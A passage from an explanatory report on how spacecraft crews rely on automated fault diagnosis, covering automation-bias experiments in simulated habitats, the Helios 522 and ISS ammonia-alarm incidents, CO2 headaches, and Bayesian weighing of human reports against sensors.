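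The two organisations needed different remedies. At OceanGate the decision rested with one man who wanted to continue, and people who objected had lost their jobs. More sensors would have helped little there. An independent engineer with the power to stop the dives could have insisted on the comparison. At NASA many people could have asked for a test, and Hansen argues that almost anyone in the organisation could have helped prevent the accident. But each expected an uninteresting result and a lot of paperwork. Making it easier to ask for an hour of crew time would have done more good than adding another reviewer who shared the belief that drink bags leak.

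A diagnosis program that learned from past cases might well have made the same mistake. After 9 July, the station's records listed a drink bag as the cause of a half-litre leak, so software trained on them could have suggested the bag again a week later. No such software was involved, so this is a guess about how AI would behave. But it suggests that a maintenance log should separate what people saw from what they think caused it, and should mark any cause that nobody has tested.

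## Why do people rely on automated status reports?

People rely on automated status reports mostly because the reports are usually right and checking them takes time. In the Titan and helmet cases, people reassured one another, but with a status report the reassurance comes from a machine. Psychologists can study its effect by planting a wrong diagnosis in a report and counting how many people follow it.

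The experiments closest to life support used a simulated spacecraft atmosphere, and researchers in Berlin ran most of them. The automated aids were simple programs, not modern AI, that displayed the name of a fault and sometimes a suggested repair.

### Two kinds of error

An error of omission happens when the automation does not report a fault and the person therefore does nothing, as when a crew carries on working because the display stays green after a carbon dioxide removal unit stops. An error of commission happens when a person acts on wrong advice from the automation. For example, if the display wrongly shows a fault in an oxygen valve, the crew may replace the valve and leave the real fault unrepaired.

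Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an early experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied only on the flight instruments.

In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) asked people to spot conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. Compared with unaided people, those with an automated aid were more accurate when the aid was correct and made more errors when it was wrong.

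An aid can also fail by disappearing, which seems less harmful than giving a wrong answer. In one experiment with a simulated environmental control process, people got used to a faultless aid, which then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Those who lost the aid took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much further among those who received the wrong answer. People who lose the aid at least know that they have to find the fault themselves.

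### When it is reasonable not to check

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) that under most definitions, checking too rarely counts as complacency only if performance suffers as a result. This is awkward because two people could check equally rarely, and only the one whose machine happened to fail would count as complacent. Other researchers compare the person's rate of checking with the best possible rate, whatever the outcome.

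A rough version of that comparison needs four quantities. Let $q$ be the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check reveals the error, $L$ the time lost if nobody notices, and $c$ the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose a diagnostic aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses, and a 30-second check always reveals the error. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 20 minutes, checking saves an average of 12 seconds, which is less time than the check takes, so it is sensible to skip it. If a wrong diagnosis wastes a day, checking saves more than 14 minutes on average, and someone who skips it is complacent. Whether a person should accept a diagnosis on trust therefore depends on the consequences of an error, even when the aid is the same. When an error could cut off the oxygen supply, almost any 30-second check is worth doing.

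People rarely know $q$ and cannot estimate it well from experience. An aid that is wrong one time in 20 will still give 20 correct answers in a row 36 per cent of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

A better aid also gives people less practice at catching its mistakes. On a three-year mission with one equipment fault a week and an aid that diagnoses 99.5 per cent of faults correctly, about 46 per cent of crews would see no wrong diagnoses, and another 36 per cent would see exactly one. Most crews that saw a wrong diagnosis would therefore have no earlier one from the mission to learn from.

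In research that Merritt and colleagues review, people who had several tasks missed the most failures when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Reliability made no difference when people had only one task. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed failures looked less at the automated process. But people still missed failures when researchers moved its display to the centre of the screen, so the problem seems to be attention more than where people look. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

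### The Cabin Air Management System

*Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Yin and Wang, 2017) explains that the Cabin Air Management System began as software for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a spacecraft's closed cabin. Automation normally controls the atmosphere, while people monitor it and take over when something breaks.

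Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the version used in Berlin. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and a defective sensor. Each fault then runs as follows:

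1. A master alarm lights up and a clock starts.
2. The participant works out the cause, with or without an aid, and picks a repair from a menu.
3. The repair takes 60 seconds. Meanwhile the participant controls the affected system by hand.
4. If the repair was the right one, the light turns green. If it was wrong, the light stays red and the participant has to keep controlling the system by hand until a correct repair is complete.

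The readings needed for a diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so researchers can tell who checked the aid's diagnosis, how thoroughly and for how long. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the participant must check two readings and adjust the system twice to see how it responds.

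Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and check a simulated radio link by clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Without this extra workload, the experiments would probably find less complacency.

The task is a limited model of a real habitat. Nobody can come to harm, and a repair takes a minute, whereas the station's ammonia pump took 14 days to repair. In most of the experiments the alarm sounded for every fault, so they measured errors of commission but could not measure how often people miss a fault that raises no alarm.

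### How much should the aid do?

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) compared three levels of automation in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*. At the low level, people had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, the software also carried out the recovery unless the person objected. The support failed completely in 10 per cent of trials.

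When the automated support failed, the time people took to identify faults increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, although most researchers would have expected the high level to leave people least prepared. Records of which readings people opened suggested that, while the automation worked, those at the high level studied the fault in the time they would otherwise have spent carrying out the recovery.

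Manzey and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people may have studied the fault partly because they had nothing else to do. At the high level of automation, the software always paused for a fixed time to allow an objection before it acted, and people could not shorten the pause. Practice during the experiment also had strong effects, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the pause was what helped, a designer could add one at any level of automation.

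In their own first experiment, they removed the fixed pause. They trained 56 engineering students for most of a 4.5-hour session and assigned them to four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The other three had an aid that always displayed a diagnosis. It did nothing more for one of these groups, also listed the actions to take for another, and carried out the whole repair for the third once the participant clicked to confirm. The experiment itself ran in five 40-minute blocks, with the aid available only in the middle three.

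| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 20.9 s | 103.1 s |

People with an aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly and reported a lower workload than people working alone, who diagnosed 91 per cent correctly. All three aided groups received the same diagnosis at the same moment, but the group with automatic repair identified faults fastest because they accepted it sooner. On the most complex faults, they also tended to skip the adjustments needed to confirm the diagnosis.

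In the last block, everyone worked by hand again. All the aided groups identified faults faster than they had in the first block, thanks to practice. The students who had used automatic repair got slightly worse only at keeping oxygen within range, which the machine had been doing for them. The other aided groups improved considerably at this task.

These results conflict less with the 2002 experiment than they first appear to. Lorenz and colleagues found that the most automated aid did not harm diagnosis the most, and Manzey and colleagues found the same. The harm in the later experiment was to manual control.

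Evidence from other tasks is less favourable to high automation. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the rank with performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it declined with every step. More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of +0.51) but worsen it when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

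The pattern looked far stronger in six experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also chose or carried out actions, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. The second figure is weak evidence because it appears to rest on only two experiments, both using the Berlin cabin task. The correlations are also based on ranks, which ignore the size of a difference, so a small decline counts as much as a large one.

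On balance, crews should expect to lose some skill at the tasks automation does for them, and should practise those tasks by hand. The 2002 result is an exception worth studying because it suggests that people freed from routine actions can stay well informed if the design gives them time and a reason to look at the readings.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

At the end of the fourth block, Manzey and colleagues added a seventh fault, the first that the aid misdiagnosed. All the participants had heard in training that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

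Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The rate was 43 per cent with the diagnosis alone, 50 per cent with the list of actions and 36 per cent with automatic repair, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

People would still make fewer mistakes with the aid than without it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before the wrong one. If people accept all the correct ones and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, they misdiagnose about 2 per cent of the 19 faults, whereas people working alone misdiagnosed about 9 per cent. On these figures, an aid could be wrong one time in five before it caused as many mistakes as it prevented, provided that people kept checking in the same way. But the comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not in a habitat, and it does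 not account for a wrong aid misleading all its users at once.

Failure to check explains at most seven of these 18 cases. Those seven people had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

The logs show that people who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it moved through the readings at their usual pace. They still opened the right displays, as their training required, but Manzey and colleagues suspected that they had stopped paying attention to the contents.

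Their second experiment tested this with 88 students, all using the aid with automatic repair. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

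In the formula above, inattention reduces $d$, the chance that a check reveals an error, but the check takes just as long. Even if a habitat's log shows that someone opened every required reading before each repair, the checks might have been worthless. Asking the person to write down the value, or to state what reading would rule out the diagnosis, might better test whether they took in what they read. The Berlin experiments did not test either method.

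### What one bad experience does

The second experiment also varied people's experience of the aid. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. All 88 then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one at the end.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 followed the wrong one | 3 of 22 |
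| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One early mistake by the aid cut the share of people who followed a later mistake from about 20 per cent to 4.5 per cent. That share did not differ significantly between people who had seen 20 correct diagnoses and those who had seen five, although the theory of growing complacency would predict more errors after 20. The experiment lasted only hours, so it can't rule out a slower effect over months.

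People who saw the aid make an early mistake also kept checking its diagnoses after their trust returned. Their ratings of the aid fell sharply after the mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over the whole session, they opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92 per cent for people who had not seen the aid fail. A questionnaire about trust at the end of the session would not have shown this difference in checking.

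Trainers can use the same effect deliberately. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, the Berlin group exposed some trainees to the aid's failures during training. These trainees then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, although some complacency remained. Overall, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

The practice seems to work only for the kind of failure that people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained another 24 people on the same sort of task. Some experienced faults for which the automation gave no alarm, while the rest were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no more careful with the automation's diagnoses, and three-quarters of the participants followed a wrong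 one.

Training for a habitat would therefore have to include separate exercises for missing alarms, false diagnoses and a complete loss of the aid. These exercises are safer in a simulator, because false information planted in the live system could coincide with a real fault. They would also be worth repeating during a long mission, since nobody in these experiments had to remember the lesson for longer than a few days.

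Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding in their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Their conclusion is consistent with these results if "prevent" means "eliminate". In the Berlin experiments, many people who were only given instructions still followed the wrong diagnosis. First-hand experience of the right kind of failure reduced that number, but not to zero.

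### After a night without sleep

The Berlin group tested whether people rely more on an aid when they are tired. Each of 32 engineering students did one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had the one with automatic repair. The aid gave its one wrong diagnosis during the second session, which was the day session for half the students and the night session for the other half.

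Seven of the 16 people who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with only one of 16 at night. The tired students at night also spent longer checking each diagnosis (22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6) and opened more of the necessary readings (97 per cent, compared with 92 per cent). They seem to have known they were impaired and taken more care to compensate.

While taking this extra care at night, people responded more slowly to the radio-link icon and reported more effort. Those who had used automatic repair also had more trouble returning to manual work at the end of the night session. A tired crew might therefore check the aid well but still handle its loss badly.

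The experiment produced only eight wrong decisions in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain. One night without sleep also differs from the chronic short sleep of a long mission, where people may stop noticing how tired they are. The result still counts against the idea that overreliance is simply laziness or fatigue, because the most vulnerable people in this experiment were rested and comfortable, and nothing had yet gone wrong.

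When the aid gave this wrong diagnosis in the daytime, the seven people who followed it had opened an average of only 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings, while all nine who caught the error had opened every one. Skipped checks therefore mattered more here than in the earlier experiments, where about half of those who followed the aid had checked everything. A remedy that addressed only skipped checks, or only inattention, would miss many errors.

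### Daphne

The virtual assistant Daphne helps a crew detect, diagnose and resolve life-support faults. In *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, Josan (2024) reports tests of Daphne with 12 people in a laboratory and then with 16 people in HERA, a NASA habitat on Earth where crews live in isolation. The 16 took part in four 45-day missions, in crews of four. Researchers chose people with backgrounds similar to those of astronauts, so this is the closest match to a real crew among the experiments described here.

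Josan measured trust in Daphne with a standard questionnaire. The average score was 30.7 in the laboratory, where people worked alone. In HERA it was 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a crew. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the gap between the laboratory and the solo sessions in HERA could easily be chance. It would be interesting if crews really did trust Daphne more than individuals did, since group discussion can either raise or lower confidence.

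Josan does not state whether Daphne ever gave wrong advice in these tests. If it never did, we can't tell whether people trusted it too much. A high trust score is appropriate if the assistant is accurate but dangerous otherwise. The Berlin results also show that a person's trust can recover while they continue to check strictly.

A better test would give a HERA crew a few wrong diagnoses among many correct ones, with enough independent readings to show which ones are wrong. It would measure how many wrong diagnoses the crew followed, what they looked at first, and how many correct diagnoses they rejected. Counting the rejected correct diagnoses matters because a crew that distrusts everything gains nothing from an assistant.

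### Would trained crews and newer AI do better?

Most participants in the cabin experiments were students with a day or two of training. Astronauts train for years and know their lives depend on the equipment, so they may well check more carefully. But expertise does not fully prevent over-reliance. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid's information was wrong, the pilots did worse than without it, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was.

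The limited evidence from orbit is consistent with this. Space station crews tended to follow the diagnosis software in NASA's seven-month experiment, though this could have been reasonable if its advice was good. Real crews also have far longer than an afternoon to get used to a reliable system. Manzey and colleagues accept that laboratory sessions may not reproduce what happens over months and years, and may underestimate the loss of manual skill.

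Choosing crew members by their attitudes to monitoring might help a little. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online and found that these attitudes were moderately correlated with how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations. The correlation was 0.42, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do when an alarm sounds, so the survey is not yet a sound basis for selecting astronauts.

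Language models differ from the Berlin aid in ways that could increase or reduce reliance. Research that Merritt and colleagues review suggests that people are more complacent when an aid doesn't explain its behaviour. A language model can always produce an explanation, which should reduce complacency when it is accurate and points to readings that the crew can look up.

Other differences are less encouraging. The Berlin aid named one of nine faults, and a few readings were enough to refute a wrong diagnosis. A paragraph from a language model may contain ten claims, each of which needs its own check. In the first Berlin experiment, people opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but only 91.1 per cent for the most complex. They would probably check a long explanation even less thoroughly. If the paragraph also quotes the readings, people have less reason to open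 the original display, and an invented value could go unnoticed. These are predictions based on simpler aids, and only an experiment with planted errors would show how large the effects are.

People can also rely on an aid too little. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports two experiments in which people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. A crew that overrules a correct diagnosis may lose as much time as a crew that follows a wrong one.

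In those experiments, the aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when people made their own assessment before seeing its advice. This suggests that crews may benefit from diagnosing a fault themselves first when they have time. With four hours before carbon dioxide reaches 5 mmHg, a crew could easily spend two minutes writing down a diagnosis before the software displays its own. They would then know to look for an explanation if the two differed, and could be somewhat more confident in the diagnosis if they matched. A fault that leaves only seconds would not allow time for this, so the crew would have to rely on whatever the designers had decided in advance.

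## When a person and a sensor disagree, which should be believed?

Suppose a crew member writes down that the carbon dioxide unit is failing, and the display then shows that it is working normally. Which is more likely to be right depends on whether a person could have sensed the fault and whether the monitor could have missed it. The crew can often act sensibly before they know which is right.

### What people can sense

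People are good at detecting some faults. They hear a fan change pitch, smell hot insulation, see water and feel a draught. They can also report from places without sensors. But people stop noticing a constant odour after a few minutes, so someone who has just come in from another module is a better judge of a smell than someone who has worked there all morning.

Nitrogen and carbon monoxide have no smell or colour. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. A person in pure nitrogen still exhales carbon dioxide normally, so they may not feel short of breath as their oxygen runs out. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen, and its early effects, such as headache and nausea, are easy to mistake for an ordinary illness.

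Low oxygen is especially dangerous because it impairs the judgement people need to notice it. The Greek accident investigation board (AAIASB) describes the stages in its *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006). Judgement begins to decline between 10,000 and 15,000 feet. Above that, thinking slows, memory becomes unreliable, and people may feel elated and grossly overconfident. Some notice nothing before they pass out.

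A person's report that they feel fine is very weak evidence that there is enough oxygen, because a lack of oxygen can quickly leave them unable to recognise the problem. In a cabin at sea-level pressure, breathing air with about 8 per cent oxygen is equivalent to being at 25,000 feet, where a person sitting quietly has about three minutes to recognise the problem and act on it. At 35,000 feet, they have 45 seconds. These figures come from people who had been breathing oxygen until researchers disconnected their masks, and someone who had been breathing ordinary air would have less time.

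Carbon dioxide usually gives more warning, but the warning varies. In *Carbon Dioxide Physiological Training at NASA*, Law, Young and colleagues (2017) describe how astronauts breathe up to 8 per cent carbon dioxide (60 mmHg) in training to learn their own symptoms. Fewer than half of the 130 astronauts who filled in symptom forms reported a headache. Symptoms differed widely between people and over time, so Law and colleagues recommend periodic refresher training.

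### Helios Airways flight 522

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with 121 people aboard. An engineer had checked the cabin for leaks early that morning. The cabin pressure switch was on manual instead of automatic, so a valve stayed about 12 per cent open and the cabin lost air as the aircraft climbed.

A green light showed that the switch was on manual. The pilots missed it while setting up the cockpit and again during two checklists. AAIASB noted that a green light, unlike an amber or red one, does not usually suggest a problem.

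About five and a half minutes after take-off, a horn sounded because the cabin air had become as thin as at 10,000 feet. The pilots should have put on oxygen masks and stopped climbing. But the same horn warns that the flaps or other controls are wrongly set for take-off, and the captain radioed the airline to report that warning instead. He must have been wrong, because the take-off warning is designed to sound only on the ground.

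A second alert followed, probably because the thin air had set off the detectors for the equipment cooling system. At about the same time, the passengers' oxygen masks dropped, which lit another indicator that the pilots seem to have missed. The captain concentrated on the cooling. When an engineer in Larnaca asked him to confirm that the pressure panel was on automatic, he asked where the circuit breakers for the cooling were.

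The last radio transmission came less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel, and everyone aboard died.

The warnings were correct, but the pilots misread them. Lack of oxygen probably doesn't explain their first mistake, because the cabin had only just reached 10,000 feet. AAIASB put more weight on stress and habit. Pilots usually hear that horn in connection with take-off, often while testing it, and most will probably never hear it for a loss of pressure. Lack of oxygen could explain why the pilots on this flight never corrected the mistake.

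The engineer who asked the right question was on the ground, breathing normal air. He had also worked on that panel a few hours earlier, which gave him a reason to suspect it. The two pilots were meant to check each other, but they were breathing the same thin air, which could impair them both. When a pressure or oxygen alarm goes off, a crew should put on masks before discussing whether the alarm is right, then talk to someone outside the affected air if possible.

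### Headaches on the space station

On the space station, by contrast, people complained while carbon dioxide readings were within limits. *Assessing the Health and Performance Risks of Reduced Carbon Dioxide Exposures* mentions a cluster of reports of ill effects at levels well below the limit then in force, which was 5.3 mmHg for a 180-day stay.

In 2014 Jennifer Law and colleagues published a study comparing astronauts' headaches with carbon dioxide levels. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) summarises the data, which covered 49 astronauts on Expeditions 2 to 31. Nineteen of them reported headaches, on 46 days in total, against 1,670 days with no report. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Indicates CO2 May Cause Astronauts' Headaches* (2014) states that the odds of a headache report doubled with each extra 1 mmHg of carbon dioxide. After NASA took steps to keep the level at 4 mmHg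 or less, the weekly risk fell from about 3.3 to 1.6 per cent.

NASA's current standard limits the one-hour average for carbon dioxide to 3 mmHg, where earlier requirements allowed between 3.8 and 7.5. The study's rule that each additional 1 mmHg doubles the odds of headache helps explain this limit. NASA estimates that a seven-day average below 2.5 mmHg keeps the risk of headache under 1 per cent. Another 0.5 mmHg multiplies the odds by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which gives the 1.4 per cent risk that NASA accepts at 3 mmHg. The station often runs higher, typically between 2.3 and 5.3 mmHg, according to *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025).

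In this case the crews' complaints helped to correct a limit, even though nobody had shown that a sensor was faulty. NASA also notes that carbon dioxide can vary from place to place in ways that fixed sensors do not measure. A sensor may therefore be accurate when it reads 2.0 mmHg, while a person nearby has a headache from breathing air with more carbon dioxide. Holding a portable meter near the person's face would help to check this.

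Whether carbon dioxide causes the headaches is less certain. For *Frequency and Clinical Features of Space Headache Experienced by Astronauts*, van Oosterhout, Perenboom and colleagues (2024) gave 24 astronauts a questionnaire daily for a week and then weekly until the end of the mission. Twenty-two reported a total of 378 headaches, far more than the earlier study found, and the headaches were not associated with carbon dioxide.

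That result weakens the case but does not overturn it, because the CO2 level may have varied too little for an effect to show. The astronauts flew between 2011 and 2018, and *CO2 on the International Space Station* reports that NASA had held the daily average to 4 mmHg or less since 2010. Space Daily's *Russian, US scientists spar over causes of astronauts' headache* (2021) reports a different objection from Russian specialists, that NASA asked for lower levels in 2008 based on subjective complaints, without medical examinations to look for other causes. Weightlessness, for example, shifts fluid towards the head and can produce similar symptoms.

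If the 2014 figures are right, only the presence of a headache is useful evidence. If NASA's estimate is extended, the risk of a headache is about 0.7 per cent at 2 mmHg and 5 per cent at 5 mmHg. A headache is nearly eight times as likely at the higher level, but about 95 people in 100 would still report nothing.

### Weighing a report against a green light

Bayes' rule combines evidence of this kind. If $F$ means that there is a fault, $H$ that the habitat is healthy and $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

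$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

The new odds of a fault are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there is not.

Suppose a fault is present in 0.1 per cent of cases. A crew member reports a problem in 50 per cent of cases with the fault and 2 per cent of cases without it, so a report is 25 times more likely when the fault is present. The monitor shows green in 99.9 per cent of cases without the fault. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real habitat.

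Out of a million occasions, 1,000 would involve the fault, and the crew member would report 500 of them. The other 999,000 would be healthy, but the crew member would mistakenly report a fault on 19,980 of them. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of faults, it stays green for five of the 500 correct reports and about 19,960 of the mistaken ones. When the crew member reports a fault and the monitor is green, the chance of a fault is therefore 5 in 19,965, or about 0.025 per cent, so the monitor is almost certainly right.

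Suppose this kind of fault also disables the monitor half the time. The light then stays green for 250 of the correct reports, and the chance of a fault rises to about 1.2 per cent. If a second person independently reports the same thing, the chance rises to about 24 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| One report, green light from a monitor that misses 1% of faults | 0.025% |
| One report, green light from a monitor that misses 50% | 1.2% |
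| Two independent reports, green light from a monitor that misses 50% | 24% |
| No report, alarm from a monitor that misses 1% | 34% |
| No report, alarm from a monitor that misses 50% | 20% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 50 because of the monitor's miss rate alone. The relevant miss rate is for the fault the person's report suggests, and it can be much higher than the monitor's average. A carbon dioxide sensor might catch 99 per cent of failures in the removal unit but almost no pockets of stale air. A learned model may often miss faults unlike its training data.

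The last two rows cover the case where the alarm sounds and nobody has noticed anything. A monitor that misses half of all faults gives little reassurance when it shows green, but its alarm is still strong evidence because false alarms are as rare as before. A crew would be wrong to ignore an alarm just because the same monitor had missed a fault the previous month.

The starting probability also matters. If somebody serviced the equipment that morning and the chance of a fault is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, a single report contradicting the less reliable monitor raises the probability of a fault to about 11 per cent. This is why the engineer's question to the Helios captain made sense.

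### When two people agree

The jump from 1.2 to 24 per cent requires the second report to be independent of the first. If one crew member asks "does the air seem stuffy to you?", some people will agree out of politeness or because they are now looking for stuffiness.

Suppose the second person automatically agrees half the time and otherwise makes an independent judgement. They would then confirm a real fault 75 per cent of the time and a mistaken report 51 per cent of the time. Their agreement would multiply the odds of a fault by about 1.5 instead of 25, raising its probability only from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. Similarly, the engineers who agreed that Luca Parmitano's drink bag was to blame had already heard the crew blame it.

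Two people can give the same misleading report even if they have not spoken to each other. Both may have headaches from the same bad night's sleep, or both may be short of oxygen and feel fine. Majority voting among sensors has a similar weakness if the sensors share a cause of error. A commander can at least question people separately, before they discuss what they have noticed, and ask "do you notice anything unusual?" without naming the suspected fault.

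### From belief to action

A crew doesn't have to decide who is right before acting. Let $p$ be the chance of a fault after weighing the evidence, and $L_0$ the harm the fault would do if nobody acted. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $pL_0$. Acting costs $C$ whether or not there is a fault, and reduces the harm from a real fault to $L_1$. Acting is better when

$$C + pL_1 < pL_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\,(L_0 - L_1) > C$$

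The crew should therefore act when the probability of a fault, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the loss that acting would cause. The rule for checking an aid's diagnosis had the same form.

If sheltering from a real fault prevents a loss 1,000 times as large as the one sheltering causes, the crew should shelter whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.1 per cent. At 1.2 per cent they should shelter, even though there is a 98.8 per cent chance nothing is wrong. At 0.025 per cent they should stay where they are, but a check is still worthwhile if it causes less than a four-thousandth of the loss it would prevent.

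Checks are valuable because they change $p$, the estimated chance of a fault. Suppose $p$ is 1.2 per cent and the crew have a portable meter that detects 95 per cent of faults, gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and makes errors unrelated to the monitor's. A bad reading raises $p$ to 54 per cent, and a good one lowers it to 0.06 per cent. If carbon dioxide will take four hours to reach 5 mmHg, the crew have time to take that reading before acting. If a fault could injure them within minutes, they should take shelter and check from there.

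### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

Early on 14 January 2015, data from the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia from the cooling system might be leaking into one of the American modules. The six people aboard put on masks and went to the Russian segment twice, according to *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015).

Fairly soon after the alarm, by 8:55 a.m. Eastern time, mission control had told the crew that it was starting to look like a false indication from either a sensor or a computer relay, according to SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015). The crew still stayed in the Russian segment for another six hours. Managers from all the station's partners then met and approved the return, according to NASA's *Station Managers Allow Crew Back In U.S. Segment* (2015).

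The hatch opened at 3:05 p.m., according to CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak*. Crew members went in wearing masks, tested the air and found no ammonia. Engineers traced the alarm to an error in a computer that relays data around the station, and restarting the computer cleared the problem.

People can usually smell ammonia at concentrations well below those that injure them, so the lack of a smell might have been evidence that the alarm was false. But waiting for a smell would have meant staying in the part of the station where a burst heat exchanger could release a large amount of gas. Leaving was right given what anyone knew that morning, because the crew lost only about a day's work and a real leak could have killed them. Staying away after 8:55 was also reasonable, because even if the alarm was "probably false", there might still have been a chance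 of several per cent that the leak was real.

Sheltering had other drawbacks. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) records that the response shut down one of the two external cooling loops and equipment in four modules. Until controllers restarted that loop, the station had no backup for the other one, as had also happened after the pump shutdown of December 2013.

### The cost of false alarms

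A crew that shelters whenever the chance of a fault is 1.2 per cent will shelter unnecessarily about 80 times for every real fault. After so many false alarms, people may start to respond slowly or stop responding. The Helios accident offers some support for this worry, since the pilots associated the horn mostly with take-off and routine tests. The horn also kept sounding, which made it harder to think, and the pilots could silence it only with a button on the pressure panel.

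These harms belong in $C$. Suppose each false alarm adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the crew will ignore a later real one, and the chance of a real one during the rest of the mission is 2 per cent. The expected harm from lost trust is then $0.10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$ per cent of the loss that sheltering would avoid. Adding the 0.1 per cent for sheltering raises the threshold to 0.3 per cent, so the crew should still shelter at 1.2 per cent.

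That answer works for one alarm but cannot work for 80. At a loss of 10 percentage points per false alarm, the crew would ignore every alarm after ten false ones. A response can therefore be right in each individual case and still fail as a standing policy.

Reducing the number of alarms helps. A monitor that is right in 99.9 per cent of healthy cases will still raise about ten false alarms a week if it makes a fresh judgement every minute, but only about one every six weeks if it makes one every hour. Finding the cause of each false alarm, as NASA did with the relay computer, also gives the crew a reason to trust the next alarm.

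Practice can keep people responding to alarms they rarely hear. On the day of the ammonia alarm, former station commander Chris Hadfield wrote that he had lost count of how many times crews had rehearsed the procedure for it in the simulator, according to SpaceRef.

The largest improvement comes from making an easy check the usual first response and keeping immediate shelter for faults that can cause harm within minutes. If the crew in the example took a reading with the portable meter each time and sheltered only when the reading was bad, they would shelter unnecessarily less than once for every real fault, instead of 80 times. The meter would miss one real fault in 20, so someone who still notices a problem after a good reading should ask for a second check with a different kind of instrument.

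## How can checks be built so that they do not all fail together?

An extra check is worth adding only to the extent that it can still work when the others have failed. The portable meter in the last example helped only because its errors were independent of the monitor's. If someone had calibrated both from the same mislabelled bottle of gas, both would have been wrong for the same reason.

### Two sensors, then three

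Suppose a carbon dioxide sensor has a 1 per cent chance of having failed unnoticed, so that it shows a healthy value whatever the air is like. The simplest remedy is to add an identical sensor. When the two disagree, the crew learn that one is wrong but not which one, so the designers need a rule for the alarm. If either sensor can trigger it, the pair misses a real air problem only when both have failed, but either one can cause a false alarm. If both have to agree, false alarms become rare, but one failed sensor can keep the alarm from sounding.

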